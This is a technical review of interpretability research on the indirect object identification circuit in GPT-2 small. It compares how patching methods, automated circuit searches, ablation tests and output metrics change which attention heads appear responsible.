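Zhang and Nanda saw signs of the same problem later in the circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary". After token replacement, the pattern was the same with the names exchanged, as expected if the model is working normally on a different sentence. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the S-inhibition heads. This brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. Restoring the information about which name to avoid did not fully repair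 the model after noise, so the noise had done more than remove that information.

This evidence, which Zhang and Nanda call tentative, shows that head 0.10 breaks down in the noised run, but it does not quite explain why restoring the head does harm. If its signal were merely missing, restoring it should help or have no effect. The harm presumably arises later, where the clean signal from 0.10 meets a residual stream that still contains the noise, although they did not trace that step. The negative sign describes how the head behaves in a noised model, but a researcher with only the noise results might have classed 0.10 with the negative name movers.

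The divided attention may also explain why name mover 9.9 is detected in every token replacement setting, but under noise only with logit difference. In the noised run, it probably still copies "Mary" to some extent, so restoring its clean output makes less difference. The negative name mover is missing under token replacement because of the metric instead. The probability of "Mary" is already only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so it has almost no room to fall.

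### What automated searches return

Some automatic search methods create a second kind of disagreement by returning heads that are not in the published circuit.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 sentences from a single IOI template, with three-name sentences as the corrupted prompts. ACDC removed an edge if doing so raised the KL divergence by less than 0.0575, which left nine heads, all among the circuit's 26. The nine included name movers and S-inhibition heads but no negative name movers. One passage of the paper's appendix lists the previous token heads as recovered, but the next lists them as missing.

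Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 left 443 of the model's 32,923 edges. This added the previous token heads and both negative name movers, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative name movers.

They describe the additional heads as extraneous. That may be right, but the published circuit is a doubtful standard for judging this, because Wang and colleagues' own completeness test had shown that their 26-head circuit was incomplete. Comparing the two lists of heads cannot show whether the search wrongly included head 9.2 or the published circuit wrongly left it out.

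Attribution patching is a much faster method, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients instead of running every patch. For an edge that carries the signal $e$ and a metric $F$, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

$$\Delta F \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e}$$

Attribution patching scores every edge in the model using two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) groups these scores by the class of head where each edge starts. Edges from name movers mostly scored below zero, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, while edges from negative name movers mostly scored above zero. For the previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads, the scores centred on zero. These classes therefore stand out less,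 although each could still have a few important edges among many unimportant ones.

In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that some of the S-inhibition heads dropped out of the circuit when they used attribution patching to discard about 94% of the edges. To fix this, they used attribution patching only for a first, lenient cut, then applied edge pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges it can remove together. The combination kept all four S-inhibition heads, including head 7.3, which no setting in Zhang and Nanda's experiments had detected. It took 1,579 seconds, compared with 4 for attribution patching alone and 2,921 for edge pruning alone.

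Gu and colleagues argue that S-inhibition heads matter because they work together, so each one scores low by itself. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda detected two or three of the four by patching single heads. Scoring edges instead of heads probably matters too. An S-inhibition head sends its signal to several name movers, so edge scoring divides its effect among several connections, each of which may fall below the threshold.

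A comparison in *CircuitKIT* (July 2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, fits this reading. It scored whole heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small with six algorithms and counted how many of 15 "canonical" IOI heads were among each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components. Three variants of attribution patching recovered nine, nine and ten of these heads, mainly name movers and S-inhibition heads. IBCircuit, which learns a mask over the components, recovered five. ACDC recovered two, and CD-T, which needs no corrupted prompts, recovered none.

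All nine heads in the 2023 ACDC run belonged to the published circuit, and *CircuitKIT* attributes ACDC's much worse result in the later comparison to the protocol. ACDC returns a set of edges whose size varies, and the comparison had to convert this set into a ranking of a fixed number of nodes. The resulting top 15 included every head in layer 10, which looks more like a product of the conversion than a finding about IOI.

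CD-T's overlap was zero for a different reason. Twelve of its top 15 places went to MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had excluded from their circuit, so each counted as a miss. CD-T's selection also did well on *CircuitKIT*'s faithfulness tests, and the paper presents it as a faithful circuit that shares no heads with the canonical one. But the overlap covers only the top 15 components, while the toolkit's standard setting keeps about 70% of them, or roughly 109 of the 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The canonical heads may well be among the other components that CD-T kept.

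The published heads are even harder to recover when methods can also select individual neurons. In *S^3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) let each method choose up to 200 nodes from GPT-2 small's attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. Activation patching and their own method recovered the largest shares of the IOI circuit. Earlier methods that learn a mask by optimisation recovered far less, even with 200 nodes. Removing the nodes selected by one of these methods, pruning, left the model's accuracy on IOI unchanged. Zheng and colleagues had adapted pruning from edges to nodes, so this failure may not be typical of it. Mask-learning methods are also designed to find parts that can preserve the output when the rest is removed, and these need not be the parts whose removal does the most damage.

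### The heads that stay

The next table compares the classes of heads across the methods that provide evidence about them. The first two columns of results cover the six settings of Zhang and Nanda's experiment for each choice of token.

| Class | Second "John" corrupted | Other two names corrupted | ACDC, threshold 0.0575 | Attribution scores of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.9 in four settings; 9.6 and 10.0 never | 9.9 in six; 9.6 and 10.0 in five | Some found | Mostly negative |
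| S-inhibition | 7.9 and 8.6 in six; 8.10 in four; 7.3 never | None | Some found | Around zero |
| Negative name movers | 10.7 in six; 11.10 in five | Both in two | Missed | Mostly positive |
| Induction | 5.5 in six; 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 never | None | Not mentioned | Around zero |
| Duplicate token | 3.0 in two; 0.10 in two, as harmful; 0.1 never | None | Not mentioned | Around zero |
| Previous token | None | None | Accounts conflict | Around zero |
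| Backup name movers | None | None | Not mentioned | Not reported |

No head appears in all 12 of Zhang and Nanda's settings. Head 9.9 comes closest, appearing in ten, although it is not one of the four heads found under every metric and corruption in the first experiment. Three of those four (5.5, 7.9 and 8.6) drop out when the corruption moves to the other names, which tests for heads that carry the name to output instead of heads that handle information about the name to avoid.

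The best-supported part of the circuit is therefore the link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Patching found both classes when the experimenters tried both sets of tokens, ACDC found members of both classes at a strict threshold, and the attribution methods in *CircuitKIT* concentrated on them. Within these classes, heads 7.9, 8.6 and 9.9 have the broadest support and 7.3 has the weakest. Head 5.5 also has good support, but mainly from experiments that corrupt the second "John".

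The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, have strong effects, but ACDC misses them at the stricter threshold because of its criterion for what to keep. Their absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that they don't belong in the circuit. There is less evidence for the early heads, which the broader searches mostly failed to single out. For the previous token heads, at least, Zhang and Nanda's design made detection impossible, so the failure to find them is not evidence against Wang and colleagues' account.

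Newer work often treats the published list as the right answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) takes its groups of IOI heads and their roles from the original paper. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses all 26 heads at their specific token positions as its reference, while *CircuitKIT* uses 15 heads and does not list the negative name movers among its classes. An algorithm that ranks head 10.7, a negative name mover, near the top would gain credit under the 26-head reference but apparently waste a place in its ranking under the 15-head one.

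## How much does a circuit's score depend on the test?

Miller and colleagues kept the published IOI circuit unchanged and varied only the test on which it had scored 87%. In that test, Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole heads, leaving the circuit's own heads intact only at their specified token positions.

| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
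| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, typically close to 150% when the test respects token positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower; significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher with each increase |
| Score the two name orders separately | Higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts |
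| Average the percentages of single prompts | Substantially higher |

The labels ABBA and BABA give the order of the names, where A is the correct answer and B is the other name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is an ABBA prompt because the names appear in the order Mary, John, John, and the correct next word is "Mary". Swapping the first two names makes it a BABA prompt.

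### Nodes and edges

Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but their test ablated only heads. It therefore left intact every connection among the 26 heads, including those outside the circuit. For example, the previous token heads could still write directly to the name movers. Edge ablation also cuts the connections outside the circuit.

This test removed more of the model but gave a much higher score, so the extra connections it removed must, on balance, have been lowering the logit difference, much as the negative name movers do. Miller and colleagues do not say which connections are responsible. They find the result concerning because edge ablation at the specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed. The 87% is the score of a larger circuit, made of the same heads with all the connections between them,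 so it supports the list of heads better than the diagram of how they connect.

Edge ablation can also lower a score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for copying a token from an earlier sequence in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested the set of edges that their circuits shared across different kinds of input. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 with only those edges intact, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. The extra edges mostly raised accuracy, by as much as 0.85 in the largest model. In both studies, the circuit looked closer to the full model under the looser test, although the scores moved in opposite directions.

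### Replacement values and token positions

The effects of resampling and of dataset size probably have the same cause. A replacement value averaged over $n$ prompts equals the true mean plus some leftover signal from those particular prompts, and the variance of that leftover shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With $n = 1$, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation. Wang and colleagues used about seven prompts per template, so their 87% would probably have been higher with a better estimate of the mean.

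The replacement values come from prompts with three unrelated names, whose logits do not enter the difference between "Mary" and "John", so the stray information must affect the score indirectly. The circuit's own heads probably read this information and then handle the two relevant names less well.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* repeated the comparison in 2026 with the same 26 heads. The circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation. The paper subtracts a baseline for the fully ablated model when computing these scores, so they can't be compared directly with the 87%, but the gap between mean and resample ablation is again large.

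The effect of token positions is harder to explain. A test that treats all positions alike leaves the circuit's heads running everywhere, so it removes less of the model than the original test, yet the score fell. Miller and colleagues do not trace the cause, but some of what these heads do at the additional positions may work against the right answer. If so, the lower score does not necessarily mean the circuit is a worse match for the full model, because a drop from 150% can bring it closer to the full model's performance.

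### The order of the names

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026) offer a possible reason for the gap between ABBA and BABA prompts. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt by working out which earlier signals caused each head to attend where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different groups of prompts. A single circuit for both orders may therefore fit one order better than the other.

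The gap also appears in circuits other than the published one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits containing 5% of its edges. They searched separately with EAP-IG, a refined form of attribution patching, and with direct patching of every edge. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

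| Prompts used for the search | EAP-IG: score on ABBA | EAP-IG: score on BABA | Direct patching: score on ABBA | Direct patching: score on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

When run on a mixture of the two orders, each method returned a circuit that did much better on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. But direct patching on BABA prompts alone produced a circuit that did well on both orders. ABBA prompts are therefore not inherently harder for a circuit of this size, but the search can select edges that work poorly on them.

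A circuit's score on the IOI task also depends on the mix of prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the task as an equal mix of the two orders, which at least makes the weighting explicit.

### Averages of ratios

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. The alternative is to work out a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart the results can be:

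| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.25/2.25, or 100%, while the average of the ratios is 187.5%. To see why, write $m_i$ for the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$, $f_i$ for the circuit's, and $r_i = f_i/m_i$ for the share recovered. Then

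$$\frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \frac{\sum_i m_i r_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The ratio of averages is thus a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios, in which prompts count for more when the full model strongly prefers the right name. The plain average counts every prompt equally, so it is higher than the ratio of averages when the circuit recovers a larger share on prompts where the full model has only a slight preference. Miller and colleagues found that it was substantially higher for the IOI circuit, which suggests that the circuit tends to overshoot the full model's preference on those prompts.

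Both averages can mislead. In the example, the ratio of averages is 100% even though the circuit is off by a full logit on both prompts, because the errors cancel. A few prompts where the full model's difference is close to zero can dominate the average of ratios. If the full model's difference on a prompt is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.4, that prompt scores 40,000%.

### Scores above 100% and below 0%

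A score above 100% means that the ablation removed something that normally suppresses the answer, as happened with the negative name movers. Capping scores at 100% would have hidden this effect in the edge-level test.

A negative average means the circuit favours the wrong name on average, provided the full model favours the right one. On a single prompt, a negative ratio can also mean the full model is wrong and the circuit is right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found that under mean ablation the 26-head circuit chose the same name as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on 15.2% of those it got wrong. The test allowed only two names, so the circuit was right on the other 84.8% of the model's errors.

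When a formula subtracts a baseline, a negative score instead means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Such formulas can also produce extreme scores when the baseline is close to the full model's score. Across several tasks and models, Rai and colleagues found that 125 of 817 scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and they left these uncapped, the lowest at −0.85 and the highest at 2.49.

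### Variation between prompts

Even when the test is held fixed, the IOI circuit's score varies widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Very small denominators can explain the outliers, but can hardly explain such a wide spread in the middle half. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others, and these errors offset each other.

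The 87% may be a fair estimate of how much of the total logit difference the circuit carries, but we can't use it to predict the result for any one sentence. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for that worst case. They combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts, ran the circuit on all million pairs under resample ablation of edges, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. A divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gave the tokens the model expected probabilities about 170 times too low, in a geometric average weighted by the model's own probabilities.

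The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit that are otherwise inactive. Their test is stricter than one that compares only two names, because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and the corrupted prompts could also mention a different object and place. Some of the divergence may therefore have little to do with how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John".

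### Which choices have a right answer?

Miller and colleagues argue that the test should match the claim. If researchers specify a circuit as a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, the ablation should take those positions into account. For the IOI circuit, the test that matches the claim is the one that typically gave a score close to 150%. Researchers who report a mean ablation should also use enough prompts to estimate the mean well.

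Other choices depend on the question being asked. The compiled models showed this for the replacement value. The ratio of averages suits a question about the total logit difference, but a question about typical prompts needs the distribution of individual scores. Pooling ABBA and BABA prompts makes sense for a claim about the mixture, but not for a claim that one mechanism handles both orders.

### Would another test have led to another circuit?

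Miller and colleagues infer from the shifting scores that Wang and colleagues might have discovered a different circuit, and therefore a different algorithm, if they had used another test. But a different score does not in itself change the list of components. Wang and colleagues chose their heads by path patching, which Miller and colleagues classify as resample ablation of edges, and ran the node-level test with mean ablation afterwards. A different result on that test would not have removed any head from the list, though it might have lowered their confidence and led them to look for missing parts. A good score does not determine the list either, as the naive circuit of 13 heads showed.

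The inference is stronger when the test itself selects the components, as in an automated search. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* describes such a search for IOI, which started from the published circuit and made 63 additions, each a head at a particular position, using a criterion that rewarded reproducing the full model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The different test produced a different list of components, but because the search could only add to the circuit, it cannot show whether the new test would have excluded any of the original 26 heads.

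Showing that two circuits implement different algorithms takes more evidence than showing that their parts differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same search three times on fresh prompts of the same kind. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet when they tested circuits on each other's prompts, average accuracy in each of the five models was 99.0% to 101.7% of the accuracy on the circuits' own prompts. They conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation by interchangeable routes. By contrast, the additions to the IOI circuit changed which name it chose on most of the model's errors.

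## How does the metric change which components look responsible?

When researchers patch one component at a time, they rank the components by how much each patch changes a metric calculated from the model's output. They can choose from several metrics, and the ranking depends partly on which one they use.

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ and $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$ its probability. Let $r$ be the right answer and $w$ the chosen wrong one.

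| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Probability | $p_r$ |
| Log probability | $\log p_r = z_r - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$ |
| Logit difference | $z_r - z_w = \log p_r - \log p_w$ |
| KL divergence from the clean run | $\sum_v p_v^{\text{clean}} \log (p_v^{\text{clean}} / p_v)$ |
| Top-answer accuracy | 1 if $r$ has the highest logit, otherwise 0 |

The effect of a patch is the metric in the patched run minus the metric in the unpatched run. For KL divergence, Zhang and Nanda reverse the subtraction, so that a positive effect always means the output moved towards the clean run.

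### The same push, different scores

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and removing a component lowers the logit difference between them by 1. The resulting change in each answer's probability depends on the logit difference before the removal.

| | Logit difference from 4 to 3 | Logit difference from 0.5 to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.98 to 0.95 | 0.62 to 0.38 |
| Log probability | −0.02 to −0.05 | −0.47 to −0.97 |
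| KL divergence from the starting output | 0.012 | 0.122 |
| Top answer | stays right | becomes wrong |

The component did the same thing both times, but the drop in probability is about eight times as large in the second case. The slope of the probability explains this:

$$\frac{\partial p_r}{\partial z_r} = p_r(1 - p_r)$$

The slope of $p_r$, the probability of the right answer, is largest at $p_r = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero at both ends. The slope of the log probability is $1 - p_r$, so it approaches zero only when $p_r$ is close to 1.

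Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They consider logits the more natural unit because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are approximately a linear function of the sum of these vectors. If a head always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1, it contributes the same amount to the logit difference whatever the other components do. The argument is weaker for a head whose output depends on how confident the model already is.

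Accuracy is a more misleading metric than probability. Many components usually contribute to an answer, but when measured by accuracy, only the one that pushes the model over the threshold looks responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend accuracy for confirming a circuit, which means checking whether the model still gets the answer right, but not for finding one. Whether to use logit difference or count changed answers also became part of a dispute about patching directions.

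### Negative heads and the floor under probability

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right answer in the IOI task. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they did not detect 11.10 using probability as the metric, because the original answer, "Mary", already had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run.

A probability cannot fall below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which put the cutoff for a negative head at −0.027. A head therefore had to remove almost all the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 removed about three quarters of it, but its score of −0.022 missed the cutoff. In log probability, a fall from 0.03 to 0.008 is a drop of 1.3, which is not negligible, though the conversion is rough because these figures are averages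 over prompts.

Gaussian noise leaves "Mary" with a probability of 0.13. Negative heads then have more room to lower it, so both can be detected using probability. If the experimenter instead replaces all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" falls to 0.0005. Neither negative head can then be detected using probability, but both can still be detected using logit difference.

The floor is a particular problem for denoising because it starts from a run in which the right answer is unlikely. In a noising experiment, removing a negative head raises the probability of the right answer, and this effect is hard to detect only if that probability is already close to 1.

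KL divergence can also miss these heads. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the other two names, they detected both heads only with logit difference, not with probability or KL divergence. A floor cannot explain the KL divergence result, since KL divergence keeps growing as the probability of "Mary" approaches zero.

### What logit difference leaves out

A head that adds 2 to the logit of every name makes "Mary" more likely, but it leaves the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" unchanged. Zhang and Nanda count this insensitivity as an advantage of the logit difference, because such a head helps the model output a name but not choose the right one. Leaving out the head would be a serious omission for a researcher who wants to know why the model outputs a name at all.

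Logit difference can also give a patch a partial score for damaging the model. Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch disrupts the model so badly that both names get the same logit. The difference is then 0, and the patch scores 0.5 on the usual scale, as if it had restored half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately, to see whether the right one went up or the wrong one came down.

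When a question has more than two answers, the experimenter also has to decide what to compare the right one with. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options and measures the change in the right answer's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all four. Some components help mainly by lowering the wrong options' logits, and measuring only the right answer's logit would miss them.

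### What KL divergence adds

KL divergence can be measured without choosing a wrong answer, and it increases with any departure from the clean output, including one that improves performance. It also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task. On clean IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 0.48, so about half the probability is on other tokens. A component that only shifts some of that probability from "the" to "them" would register an effect.

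KL divergence is also prone to rounding errors. When two distributions differ by a small amount $\delta$, their KL divergence is typically of the order of $\delta^2$, but standard code computes it by adding larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so the rounding errors can be larger than the divergence itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested this on circuit searches that ablate one edge at a time. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, or off by more than 10%. At the default 32-bit precision, 19% of the edge scores were wrong for IOI in GPT-2 small, 46% for the greater-than task in the same model, and 59% for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

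The rounding errors affected scores below about $10^{-6}$, but the 1,000 highest-scoring edges stayed the same. But at 16-bit precision, only 38% of the top 1,000 edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. Computing the divergence directly from the logits removed nearly all the errors. The two ACDC thresholds reported for IOI, 0.0575 and 0.00398, are thousands of times larger than $10^{-6}$, so rounding probably did not affect those circuits much.

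Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also had numerical problems with KL divergence and used the difference in probability between right and wrong answers instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe logit difference as the metric researchers generally recommend.

### Negative heads in an automated search

Conmy and colleagues found the negative name movers with ACDC when they used KL divergence and a low threshold, but never when they used logit difference. The rule for removing an edge shows why. Let $H$ be the current circuit, $H'$ the same circuit without the edge, $D$ the KL divergence from the full model, and $F$ the logit difference. ACDC removes the edge if

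$$D(H') - D(H) < \tau \quad \text{or, with logit difference,} \quad F(H) - F(H') < \tau$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is positive. Removing an edge from a negative head usually raises the logit difference, so $F(H) - F(H')$ is negative and falls below any threshold. ACDC discards the edge however strong its effect. With KL divergence, the same removal moves the output away from the full model's, and ACDC keeps the edge if the move is large enough.

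Maximising the logit difference can also produce a circuit that does the task far better than the model. Some of the smaller IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Conmy and colleagues also tried setting ACDC to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. In one run, the circuit's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0. Whenever it was above the target, removing a helpful component brought it closer, so the outcome depended on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. Conmy and colleagues also tried removing only edges whose removal barely changed the logit difference in either direction. In principle, this protects negative heads, but it recovered the IOI circuit less well than maximising the logit difference did.

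The next table shows how well three search methods recovered the edges of published circuits. Each cell gives the score for KL divergence first, then the score for the task's own metric. A score of 1 is perfect recovery. The task metric is logit difference for IOI and docstring (completing Python documentation), and probability difference for greater-than.

| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance scoring |
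|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 / 0.589 | 0.823 / 0.707 | 0.789 / 0.836 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 / 0.461 | 0.806 / 0.812 | 0.693 / 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 / 0.972 | 0.937 / 0.942 | 0.805 / 0.821 |

Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed metric they tried. But its advantage is largest for ACDC, and head importance scoring did slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks. The scoring takes the absolute value of each estimated effect, so a strong negative head still gets a high score. The trouble with logit difference in ACDC therefore comes at least partly from ACDC's rule, which penalises only a fall in the metric.

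### Other tasks

Zhang and Nanda also compared metrics on the docstring and greater-than tasks. With token replacement, they detected these heads:

| Detected by | Docstring, four-layer model | Greater-than, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| All three metrics | 3.0, 3.6 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
| Logit difference and KL divergence | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Logit difference only | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 3.5 | 10.4 |
| KL divergence only | none | 10.7, as negative |

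The probability metric detected only the heads in the first row, so its list was the shortest both times. In the docstring task, only logit difference detected head 0.5, which belongs to the published circuit, but it also detected four heads outside that circuit. Every metric detected the heads with the largest effects, 3.0 and 3.6.

The metric can also change which token position looks important. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the last token of the subject (such as the last token of a landmark's name) by the total at the subject's middle tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last subject token had the larger effect on probability, but the middle tokens had the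 larger effect on logit difference. One likely reason is that probability rises steeply once a patch makes the right answer competitive with the other candidates, which exaggerates the largest effects.

Dividing by a small number can exaggerate effects further. For arithmetic in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Nanda tried an earlier metric that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its starting probability. This produced an extremely sharp peak at certain layers, mostly because the starting probability was tiny. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues scored whole circuits, the worst scores on single prompts tended to occur where the full model responded only weakly to the change of prompt.

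Sometimes the metric hardly matters. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a measure of similarity between internal activations, on a single task in Llama-3.1-8B, and found nearly the same heads and neurons with both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for each patch, since this takes little computation beyond running the model. Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any one result. When the results differ, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most.

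### What head 10.7 does

Head 10.7 is "negative" in its effect on IOI, but it would be strange for training to produce a head whose main effect was to make the model worse. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data, and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily.

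One example is the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, making "war" more likely. In IOI, the name movers copy "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary" in the same way, but here "Mary" is the right answer. The suppression is too weak to change the model's top choice.

The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the head's query represents a prediction of the token, the head attends most to that token's key.

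McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered the logit of the token in question. To score the result, they compared it with mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output:

$$1 - \frac{\text{KL divergence with only copy suppression left}}{\text{KL divergence with the head's direct effect ablated}} = 76.9\%$$

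This figure also depends on the metric. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in the model's loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token), but 45% when measured by the average absolute change. If the actual next token has a very low probability, the head can change the loss considerably while barely affecting KL divergence. Increases and decreases also cancel out in the average change in loss, and the head raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it.

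Head 10.7's score of 76.9% was the highest, but it is less impressive than it sounds because the same test explained more than half the effect of many other late heads. A stricter test, which recomputed the head's attention using only the direction that represents the predicted token, recovered just 25%, or 61% after adjustments. The main account still has good support, because the weights and the behaviour on ordinary text are both consistent with it.

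On average, the head lowers the model's loss. Removing its direct effect also changes how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, although McDougall and colleagues do not know whether this is why such heads form. They found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models.

Copy suppression also reduces the effect of ablating the name movers. The negative heads then have less copying of "Mary" to suppress, so they subtract less from its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later components to the two negative heads.

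## Why can a head look useless alone but matter in combination?

Removing the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small lowers its logit difference on indirect object identification (IOI) by only about 5%, because the negative name movers then reduce that difference less and other heads copy the name instead. A head's score in a patching experiment therefore depends on what the rest of the model does during that experiment.

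### Two components and a gate

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with a toy circuit in which components A and B feed a third component, and only the third writes to the output. Suppose the third component is an OR gate, so it works if either A or B carries the right signal. Noising A or B alone in a clean run doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal, so both look useless. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings back the right answer, so denoising reveals that both matter.

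If the third component needs both signals, as in an AND gate, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour. Denoising only one of them has no effect, because the other is still corrupted.

AND gates are common because later components build on earlier ones. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head fails because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron works because its stored activation already reflects both words.

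*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that automated searches mostly use noising and therefore cannot fully recover OR gates. The smallest faithful circuit needs only one edge into each OR gate, so a search for it can leave out the others without lowering the circuit's score. This fits the naive 13-head IOI circuit, which left out the backup name movers and still scored well on faithfulness.

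### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues examined their eight backup heads in the intact model and found that four already behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the other two attended mainly to "John". The researchers suspected that dropout during training had caused the compensation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal in 2026. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as expected from something like an OR gate.

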